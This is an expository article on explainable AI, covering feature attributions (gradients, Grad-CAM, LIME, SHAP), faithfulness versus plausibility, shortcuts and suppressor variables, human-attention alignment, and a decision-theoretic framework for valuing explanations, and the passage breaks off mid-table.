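# Model explanations and task-specific assistance: who an explanation is for, and why what matters to a model may not be what a person needs

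## What does a model explanation tell its reader?

A model explanation is an account of what led a machine-learning model to an output. Most modern models compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons, so researchers in explainable AI build separate tools to produce the account, which may take the form of highlighting over an image, a ranked list of inputs, a few similar cases from the training data, or a paragraph of prose. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, define an explanation broadly, as any information that helps a user understand why a model decides as it does and pass that understanding on to others. The people who receive these accounts usually have a problem of their own to solve, and a description of the model may or may not help them solve it.

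In the post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, John Zech examined a neural network that estimates the chance of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and drew a heatmap over one of the scans it had scored. Only 1.2% of scans in the dataset carried the diagnosis, so the 5% chance the network gave this scan was high, ranking at the 97.5th percentile. The suspicious area lay mostly in the lower half of the right lung. Zech's map divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and coloured each square by the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of disease, judging from that square, to the baseline chance. The squares that raised the estimate most lay along the bottom edge of the image, outside the lungs, and two of the most worrying parts of the lung had lowered it.

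Zech guessed that the framing indicated which scanner or scanning protocol was used, and that some scanners are used on sicker patients. The study behind the post makes the guess credible. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained another network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for two of the three systems.

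Suppose a doctor has the scan, the score and the map, and must decide whether to start treatment. She learns from the map that the score depends a good deal on something other than the lungs, so she may discount it. That could be a mistake, because Zech thought the network's prediction was right in this case, and discounting the score doesn't give her a diagnosis. She still needs to know what the patch in the right lung is. Even then, Zech and colleagues note that findings on the film are necessary but not sufficient for diagnosing pneumonia, which also depends on the patient's clinical features.

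### How the main kinds of explanation work

Other explanation tools would have coloured the scan in Zech's map by different rules. Most of them produce a feature attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each part of the input influenced the output. A feature attribution shown as highlighting over an image or text is called a saliency map.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, get their saliency map from a gradient. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score that a network gives to class $c$, say pneumonia, for an image $I$. Close to one particular image $I_0$, a linear function approximates the score:

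$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the score changes with one pixel value. The map shows the absolute value of each entry, or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the colour channels, $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. The brightest pixels in the map are those where a small change would change the score the most. Because the map omits the sign, brightening one of these pixels in the image may lower the score.

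Pixel-level maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM instead uses a late layer of the network, where each channel carries more information about the class. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, the method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel and averages that gradient over the image to get one weight per channel. It then sums the weighted channels and keeps only the positive values, which removes evidence against the class. The reader gets a coarse map of the regions that supported one class.

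LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, does without any access to the network's insides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of one input by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. They run the model on every copy and fit a simple local surrogate model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. Formally, LIME picks

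$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, and $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the input $x$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ is the error that $g$ makes in imitating $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In practice $g$ is a weighted sum over a handful of words or patches, and its weights are the explanation. They describe the simple rule that best imitates the model near $x$. Someone has to choose how wide a region around $x$ to consider, and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticize the method for leaving unclear what that choice controls in the explanation.

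SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players are the input features, and the payout is the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this case. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average, reveal the features one at a time, and record how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so they average over all orders:

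$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction for someone who knows only the features in $S$. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive attribution has all three of these properties: the scores and the average prediction add up to the model's prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature has a larger effect.

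An invented example shows how much two of these methods, gradients and SHAP values, can differ. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.5 for each degree of temperature and by 0.02 for each year of age, and the average patient is 50 years old with a temperature of 37.5 °C. An 80-year-old arrives with a temperature of 39 °C. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the average, so temperature gets 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and age gets 0.02 × 30 = 0.60. The two look about equally important. The gradients are 0.5 and 0.02, so on a chart temperature would look 25 times as important as age. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures how much a small change in a feature would change the score, while the SHAP value measures how much the feature contributed to the difference between this patient's score and the average. If the same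 patient had a temperature of exactly 37.5 °C, the SHAP value for temperature would be zero, though a doctor might find the absence of a fever the most informative fact in the case.

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM are the most prevalent explanation tools in medical AI, according to the review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*. Other tools point to training data. The simplest retrieve the training cases that the model represents as most like the present one. Data attribution estimates how much the output owes to a particular training case $z$, which is the difference

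$$f_{D}(x) - f_{D \setminus z}(x)$$

between the output of a model trained on the full dataset $D$ and that of a model trained without $z$. Retraining once for every case would cost too much, so practical methods approximate the difference. With retrieval, a doctor who sees five earlier X-rays learns which ones resemble hers by the model's measure; with data attribution, she learns which ones shaped its output. Whether those patients resemble hers medically is something she has to judge for herself.

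Written rationales are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the least closely tied to the model's computation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts them by whether the system produces the answer or the rationale first. Some systems choose an answer and then generate a rationale from the input and the answer, so the rationale cannot have influenced the answer. Others write the rationale first and condition the answer on it. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering, has this second form, but even then the text may rationalise an answer that other factors determined. The reader learns for certain only what justification the system produces for its answer.

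### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, from plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. It can also be plausible when the model's answer is wrong, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit.

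An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A program trained on explanations people wrote could attach a fluent paragraph to every prediction another model makes. The paragraphs would sound right because the program learned to imitate human explanations, but they need not reflect the other model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees such a paragraph beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the model's reasoning.

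Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf, and LIME highlighted the snow. This explanation accurately described the classifier, even though snow is an absurd reason to call an animal a wolf.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and have no use for the explanation. Researchers therefore change the input and observe the effect. To test highlighted text for comprehensiveness, they delete the highlighted words and measure how far the model's confidence falls. To test it for sufficiency, they keep only those words and check whether the prediction stays the same. For a written rationale, they insert a word that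 changes the model's answer and check whether the new rationale mentions it. These tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and Sun still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Since every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect none to be perfectly faithful and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of labeling explanations faithful or unfaithful.

Usefulness is a third quality, and it doesn't always accompany the other two. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that correctly highlights a breast lesion on a mammogram. The radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map adds nothing about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing,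 so they accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. The system improves their performance even though none of its highlights reflects how the model reached its answer.

### From describing the model to helping the user

These cases suggest an argument about how to design help for people who use models:

1. A model explanation describes what led a model to an output.
2. The person who receives it has a task, and something counts as help only if it improves how that person does the task.
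3. What influenced the model need not be what the task requires.
4. So a designer should work out the help from the task, and describe the model only where the task calls for it.

Explanations describe models by definition. Even the broad definition from Ras and colleagues, which mentions the user, refers only to the user's understanding of the model. Help, also by definition, must improve the task. But the task varies from reader to reader, so somebody has to find out what it is. People explain things to one another for at least five purposes, according to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*: to learn, to check someone's understanding, to correct it, to assign blame, and to persuade.

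Zech's X-ray is enough to show that what influences a model can differ from what a person needs. But the argument's conclusion holds only if the two differ often, in tasks that matter. If they differed once in a thousand cases, a designer could reasonably attach a saliency map to every output and do nothing more. The argument also assumes, though the list omits it, that designers can discover what a task requires and build help that works better than a ready-made explanation. Only studies with users can establish either point, and machine-learning researchers seldom run them. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and 11% included a user study.

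Ribeiro and colleagues would raise a different objection. In their opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor compares the list with her medical knowledge and decides whether to trust the prediction. If deciding whether to trust the model is part of her task, a description of the model is relevant to that task. This seems right in many settings, provided the reader knows enough to recognise a bad reason. But it also assumes that a bad reason is a reliable sign of a wrong answer, which it was not on Zech's scan. The doctor was also only an illustration, and the participants in the 2016 experiments were crowd workers judging text classifiers and graduate students looking at photographs of huskies and wolves.

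Task-specific assistance is help that a designer builds to improve how a specific user performs a specific task, whether or not it describes the model. For the doctor with the X-ray, it might be an outline around the suspicious patch, an earlier film of the same patient, or a prompt for the symptoms that would support or count against pneumonia. The network need not have used any of this information. The misleading punctuation highlights would technically qualify too, which is troubling because they give users a false belief about the model. A designer who knew when the model's answers were likely to be wrong could show users that instead.

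A model explanation can be task-specific assistance when the task is about the model. The 27 graduate students in the husky experiment had to say whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world. Ten trusted it before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards. The snow highlighted in those explanations would not help someone who needed to know which animal was in the photograph.

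## Why can an input matter to the model and be of little use to the person?

The snow behind the husky strongly influenced the classifier but was no help in identifying the animal. That mistake is easy to spot because anyone can see that snow is the wrong thing to go by. Often, the highlighted input looks sensible and the highlight is faithful to the model, but the person still gets little from it.

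### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why it is right. The framing of Zech's X-ray was probably one. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) deliberately built one in *Feature salience*. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats. Networks trained on these photographs scored 0.92 on new ones watermarked in the same proportions. The score is the chance that a network rates a randomly chosen dog as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat, so guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers put the watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats, the score dropped to 0.79. Networks trained with the watermark spread evenly between cats and dogs scored 0.89 on those photographs, so the drop came from the shortcut and not from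 the watermark obscuring the animals.

A person could also use the watermark. Answering "dog" whenever the mark appears and "cat" otherwise is right 80% of the time, as long as the proportions stay the same. But anyone who can see the animal doesn't need the rule, and it fails once the photographers mark their pictures differently.

Clark and colleagues ran five attribution methods on the networks that had learned the watermark shortcut, on networks trained with evenly spread watermarks, and on networks trained without watermarks. The saliency maps highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Its presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while its role in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Part of this highlighting could be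 faithful, since the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on marked photographs. Still, a reader can't tell from a highlighted watermark whether the network depends on it. Changing the watermarks and measuring again did expose the shortcut, but that is a developer's job.

### Evidence already seen, and facts left out

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, imagine a radiologist who learns that an AI based its cancer diagnosis on a patch of tissue she had already identified as cancerous. They expect her to trust the diagnosis, but she may count the patch twice. Suppose 20% of patients like hers have cancer, and a patch like this one is four times as common in patients with cancer as in those without. The patch moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, so she puts the chance of cancer at 50%. Then the model flags the scan, and its explanation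 map highlights the same patch. If she treats this as fresh evidence of the same strength, the odds become 4:1 and the chance 80%, though the scan has shown nothing new. The model's agreement makes it less likely that she misread the patch, but it isn't equivalent to finding a second one.

At other times the model never receives the fact that would decide the case. Suppose the patch in the right lung on Zech's scan also appears, unchanged, on a film of the same patient from two years earlier. That would suggest an old scar rather than pneumonia, and it might be all the doctor needs. A feature attribution scores only the model's inputs, so if the network takes one film at a time, the earlier film can't receive a score. A SHAP chart would still look complete, because its scores always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. A plain list of the network's inputs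 might do more to remind the doctor of the old film than any ranking of them.

### Where the output is sensitive, and what follows from that

In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) considers the possibility that attribution maps fall short because they show where in an image a model's evidence lies but not what that evidence is. A bright spot over a lung on the map could reflect density, an edge, or a metal clip lying over the tissue. The doctor has to guess which, and she will tend to choose whatever she would have found interesting herself.

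Knowing which feature a model uses doesn't tell a person what to do about it. Suppose a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that the model may be using sex to predict performance at work, or to remove the influence of sex from another input, which would make the output depend less on it. A regulator would object to the first use and might welcome the second, but both can give sex a high importance score.

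The same difficulty affects advice about what to change. Counterfactual explanations list changes to the input that would alter the output, such as a higher salary on a loan application. In medicine, an input may be a symptom of the disease. If a model uses temperature to predict risk, a drug that reduces fever will lower the risk score but may not affect the infection. A counterfactual explanation can therefore be accurate about the model but a poor guide to treatment.

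### An input that helps only by subtraction

A model can put weight on an input only because it helps remove noise from another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) illustrate this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* with two channels of brain measurements. One records the signal of interest mixed with strong noise, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only that noise. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal. The second channel is a suppressor variable, meaning an input that improves predictions in this way despite having no statistical relation to the target.

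In the smallest example, let $s$ and $n$ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. The model receives $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$ and is used to predict $s$. If it outputs $x_1 - x_2$, it is always right.

| $s$ | $n$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output $x_1 - x_2$ | SHAP for $x_1$ and $x_2$, treating them as independent | SHAP for $x_1$ and $x_2$, allowing for their correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
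| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 and −1 | −½ and −½ |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 and 1 | −1 and 0 |

Someone who sees only $x_2$ can predict the target 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Someone who sees only $x_1$ knows the answer when $x_1$ is 2 or −2, which happens in half the cases, and has to guess when it is 0, so she is right 75% of the time. With both inputs she can be right every time.

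The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so a saliency map, which drops the sign, colours them equally. SHAP scores depend on how the method fills in the inputs it has not revealed. If it treats the two inputs as independent, their scores have the same average size, and in the two middle rows $x_2$ gets all the credit for a correct answer that it could not predict alone. If it allows for the correlation, $x_2$ gets credit only when $x_1$ is 0, and the average sizes are 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. These scores give a much better account of what each input contributes, but $x_2$ still scores above zero.

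The imbalance can be worse than equality. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through a case in which both inputs contain noise and only $x_1$ contains the target. If the noise has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\rho\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

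When the correlation is 0.8 and $x_1$ has three times as much noise as $x_2$, the model gives $x_2$ 2.4 times the weight of $x_1$, even though $x_2$ carries no information about the target.

These scores are faithful to the model. Deleting $x_2$ from the perfect model cuts its accuracy from 100% to 75%, counting an output of zero as a guess, so a deletion test would confirm that $x_2$ matters to the model. Wilming and colleagues show that two standard tests, removing a feature and shuffling its values, both assign importance to the suppressor. A better faithfulness test wouldn't help someone who misreads the score as information about the target, because the test only checks the score against the model.

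The 2013 neuroimaging paper proposes scoring each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the table, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of brain connectivity, applies this correction to its prediction models and justifies it with nearly the same two-input example. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to non-linear models by correcting a local surrogate such as LIME's. They report fewer false attributions than other methods on the XAI-TRIS benchmark.

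Whether zero is the right score for $x_2$ depends on who is asking. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon who must decide where to remove brain tissue with an engineer building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient. The surgeon needs to know which channels reflect the brain function, and the model's weights could lead her to cut in the wrong place. The engineer needs accurate decoding, and removing the heartbeat channel would make it worse. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that an input should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. That rule suits the surgeon but is too strict in general. If the target is whether two fair coins match, neither coin alone is related to the answer, but the two together determine it.

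A reader who already has $x_1$ goes from 75% to 100% by learning $x_2$, but only if she knows to subtract it, which the highlight doesn't show. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure varies with age. The model uses age to set the baseline. A doctor who sees age near the top of a chart of important inputs could easily conclude that older patients are at greater risk, which is false in this example. The difference between the patient's blood pressure and what is normal for the patient's age would be more useful to her. Haufe and colleagues say suppressors are widespread in real data, though the proofs rest on constructed examples, where researchers know the true role of every input. It is unknown how often strong suppressors mislead doctors in practice.

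### Human gaze and model attention

Images allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can record which parts of an image people use and check them against a network's saliency map. Many networks compute attention weights, which determine how much each part of the image contributes at a given step, and people often treat these weights as a saliency map.

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave crowd workers a blurred image and a question about it, and had them sharpen the parts that would help answer the question. They shrank the workers' maps to a 14 by 14 grid, ranked the squares, and correlated the ranks with those from two networks that answered the same questions. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. The networks' maps correlated with the human maps at about 0.25 to 0.26, while the correlation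 between two people's maps was 0.62. A saliency model that predicts where people generally look, without using the question, reached 0.50.

Much of that 0.50 came from a tendency to look at the centre of the image. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not favour the centre, the saliency model's score fell to −0.06 and the networks' scores fell to between 0.04 and 0.11. In *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019) object that discarding the other maps biases the sample, and that mouse-drawn maps are a noisy substitute for eye movements.

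The networks from 2016 are long obsolete, and a newer study uses real eye tracking. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Of these, 22 described the scene (the Describe task) and the other 27 said what a person in the photograph was paying attention to (the Social task). The researchers trained four captioning models on the same data, combining two kinds of image encoder with two kinds of text decoder, and also tested two much larger public models, Molmo and Qwen3.5. They measured each map's rank correlation with human gaze and reported it as a percentage of the correlation between one person and another, which was only 0.27 in the Social task and 0.25 in the Describe task.

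| Map compared with human gaze | Social | Social, centre habit removed | Describe | Describe, centre habit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained model (convolutional encoder, LSTM decoder) | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| Worst trained model (transformer encoder and decoder) | 57% | 52% | 48% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |
| Average gaze on the other photographs | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
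| Outlines of the people in the photograph | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |

Molmo scores 94% on the Describe task, but so does a fixed map of where people usually look, which ignores the photograph. Correcting for people's habit of looking at the centre separates the two, and Molmo keeps most of its score. The best of the four trained models spread its attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 squares in the grid, whereas human gaze covered the equivalent of 18 squares in the Social task and 26 in the Describe task. A nearly uniform map can still score 89%, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the squares, but a person shown that map would see almost nothing in it.

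The gap between people and models is therefore real, but it varies and may be small for a good current model. Gaze is also an imperfect record of what people need. Christian and colleagues note that viewers explore an unfamiliar image before they know what is worth describing, so they look at some places that turn out not to matter.

### Training models to match human attention

One response to models using different evidence from people is to train them to use the same evidence. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) first measured the mismatch in 84 image classifiers. They compared the classifiers with maps of the parts of a picture that matter to people. These maps came mainly from ClickMe, a game in which a player reveals parts of a picture so that a partner, in this case a neural network, can recognise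 the object. The classifier closest to people reached 38% of the level of agreement between people. Among classifiers more accurate than that one, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose, and the most accurate, at 85.8%, reached 22%.

They then added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \bigl\lVert z(P_i(g))^{+} - z(P_i(\phi))^{+} \bigr\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

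Here $g$ is the classifier's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map of the same image. $P_i$ reduces both to progressively coarser scales, $z$ normalizes them so they can be compared, and the plus sign keeps only areas of above-average importance. The remaining terms are the usual classification error and a penalty on large weights. With this training, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, went from 28.7% to 72.6% agreement and gained 4% in accuracy.

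Two observers can use the same part of an image differently, so Fel and colleagues also ran a behavioural test. They showed 199 people pictures in which only some of the important pixels were visible and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. The retrained transformer's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels much as people's did, although the training had not required this. This is evidence that retraining changed how the model classifies images, not just its maps.

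The evidence from Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, is weaker on this point. Knights adjusted only the attention weights of a vision transformer, using maps of where people looked in 10,000 images, and compared it with a control model trained on the same maps assigned to the wrong images. The adjusted model matched human attention better than the control and the original on all five measures, and its classification accuracy stayed the same. The same procedure failed on an older convolutional network, whose accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights presents the result as an improvement in interpretability but did not test it with users. The training objective also gives some reason for doubt, because half of it rewarded the model for matching human maps and the other half penalised any change in the internal summary it uses to classify the image. A model could do well on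 both by producing a more human-looking map while giving the same answers as before.

Agreement between a model's attention and human gaze also does not always improve performance. Lai and colleagues found that guiding networks' attention towards where people look helped them outline the main object in a picture and distinguish fine-grained categories, but did little to improve how well they recognised actions in video.

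### More useful, or only more plausible?

Training maps to match human attention should make them more plausible, since people will find such maps more reasonable almost by definition. Whether it makes them more useful is harder to establish. A map that perfectly matched the reader's own attention would show her only what she had already looked at. The radiologist with the familiar patch would have this problem on every scan. A map is most informative where it differs from the reader's attention in ways worth knowing about, and training for agreement removes those differences along with the useless ones.

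Agreement is not a reliable sign that the answer is right, because a model can weight the correct region and still misread it. The user therefore can't rely on an answer just because its map looks sensible. The 4% gain in accuracy that Fel and colleagues report benefits her through better answers, which she would get even with the maps switched off.

To check their human maps, Das and colleagues showed a second group of people the images with only the chosen regions sharpened. This group answered 78.7% of the questions correctly when the people choosing the regions had known the answer, and 75.2% when they had not. People who saw the ordinary sharp image, with no map, got 80.0%. The human maps captured nearly everything needed to answer, but viewers did no better with them than with the ordinary image. Blurring the rest of an image hides detail that highlighting would leave visible, so this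 is not quite a test of saliency maps. It does show that a map can contain the right evidence without helping a person who can see the whole image.

A direct test would give people the same images and the same model answers, vary only how closely the maps match human attention, and count people's correct decisions separately for when the model is right and when it is wrong. None of the training studies did this. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, 2021) provides the nearest evidence. It found that automatic scores for attribution maps correlated poorly with how well people and the model performed together. When the task was to tell dog breeds apart, people using the model with the maps did worse than the model alone.

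An explanation that matches where a person looks is most likely to help when that person knows more than the reader. A trainee radiologist could learn from a map that matches where an experienced radiologist looks. But a hospital could instead record the experienced radiologist's gaze and show it to the trainee, regardless of which parts of the image the model used.

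## Can an explanation add anything to what the person already has?

A trainee who sees a map of where an experienced radiologist looks already has the whole scan, and so does a doctor who sees a saliency map. A program computed the saliency map from that scan, so anything the map shows about the patient was already in the scan. Whether the map can improve the doctor's decision depends on how well she was using the scan without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to measure how much room for improvement there is.

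### The score of an ideal decision-maker

Their framework describes a task by the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, the prior probability of each state, and a utility, which is a score $u(a,s)$ for taking action $a$ when the state is $s$. The person doesn't know the state when she acts, but she sees signals that bear on it. Here the signals are the input $x$, the model's prediction $\hat{y}$ and perhaps an explanation $z$.

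An ideal decision-maker knows exactly how often each signal accompanies each state. She updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Her average score with a signal $V$ is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \mid v}\,[u(a,s)]\Bigr]$$

Without any signal, she has to treat every case alike, and her best single action gives an average payoff of $R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}_s[u(a,s)]$. The value of the information in $V$ is $R_V - R_\varnothing$. Real people who see only $V$ can't beat $R_V$ on average either.

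Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient is sick and 0 if healthy. Doing nothing scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. The expected score of a biopsy then equals the chance of disease, so the ideal doctor orders one whenever that chance is above 50%.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. With no other information, a biopsy is worth 0.4 and doing nothing is worth 0.5, so she does nothing and scores 0.5. Now suppose a shadow on the scan splits the patients into two groups of equal size, with a 70% chance of disease in one and a 10% chance in the other. She orders biopsies for the first group only, and her score becomes

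$$\tfrac12 \times 0.7 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

The shadow is worth 0.1, but that figure depends on the utility as well as on the shadow. If doing nothing scored 0.8, as it might when the procedure is risky, neither group would qualify for a biopsy and the shadow would be worth nothing, although it would predict the disease just as well. A feature attribution would be the same in both cases, because the model's calculation doesn't involve the doctor's utility.

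### Why the ideal doctor gains nothing

Proposition 1 of the paper concerns an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the prediction. If a program computes the explanation from those two things, then

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

Once she knows $x$ and $\hat{y}$, $z$ can take only one value, so seeing it doesn't change any probability: $p(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = p(s \mid x, \hat{y})$. She therefore takes the same action and gets the same score. For example, the ideal doctor has already put the patient in the 70% group before a saliency map highlights the shadow, and the chance of disease is still 70% afterward.

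The formal proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Signal B is a garbling of signal A if someone could produce B from A, possibly by adding noise, without knowing the state. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out, this holds exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with A as with B, whatever her prior and the stakes. Dropping the explanation from the full set of signals leaves the input and prediction, and computing the explanation from those two restores the full set. Each set is therefore a garbling of the other, so they are equally good for every decision.

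By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing either. If the ideal doctor has all of the model's inputs, then $R_{X \cup \hat{Y}} = R_X$, and she has no use for the model.

The proposition depends on conditions that often don't hold in everyday use. A doctor who sees a score but not its inputs can learn something from an explanation, for example if it lists a blood result she hasn't seen. The ideal doctor also already knows how every feature relates to the disease. She would therefore learn nothing from a similar training case with a confirmed diagnosis, whereas a real doctor would learn how another patient's illness turned out.

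### What people miss

As Guo and colleagues point out, offering this kind of explanation assumes that people fall short of the ideal. That is a safe assumption even for experts. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a 2013 experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

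The gorilla was not a medical finding, and nobody had been asked to look for it. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a later review, found five papers that tested for this kind of lapse in radiology, and in some of them the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass. The review also notes that spotting one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to notice others. Highlighting a missed mass adds no information to the image, but it could lead the radiologist to see it.

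Guo and colleagues describe two ways people fall short. Some work from a degraded version of the input, like the radiologist who looks at the mass without noticing it. An explanation can help them if its connection to the disease is easier to use than the image's connection to it. Others have the right probabilities but choose badly, perhaps for lack of time. They might compare the highlighted features with what they know about the disease, judge how likely the prediction is to be right, and weigh it accordingly.

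In the post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman describes both as unlocking information that the input already contains. The alternative is to give information about the state directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave such estimates out of explainable AI.

An explanation can also harm people who fall short of the ideal. An ideal decision-maker can ignore a useless signal, so more information never lowers her expected score. That is not guaranteed for people who don't follow Bayes' rule. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) cites a result of Whitmeyer's that, for every rule in a whole class of other updating rules, there is some decision in which a more informative signal lowers the expected payoff. For example, if the radiologist has correctly put the chance of disease at 30%, but then counts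 a highlighted patch a second time and raises her estimate above 50%, she orders a biopsy worth 0.3 on average when doing nothing was worth 0.5.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which a researcher can estimate in order.

The theoretic value, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, is how much an ideal decision-maker gains from the input. In the biopsy example it is 0.1. The theoretic value is the most that an explanation could help a person gain from the input.

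The human-complementary value measures how much of that gain is missing from the decisions people already make. Let $A^H$ be those decisions. The value is $R_{A^H \cup X} - R_{A^H}$, the improvement in the ideal decision-maker's score when she sees the input as well as people's decisions, rather than the decisions alone.

The behavioural value of an explanation is the change in real people's average score when they receive it. Researchers estimate this change with an experiment that gives the explanation to some people and not to others.

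The table works these out for four doctors in the biopsy example, before any of them sees an explanation.

| Whom the doctor biopsies | Her score | Human-complementary value | Most an explanation could gain her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 70% group | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Everybody | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
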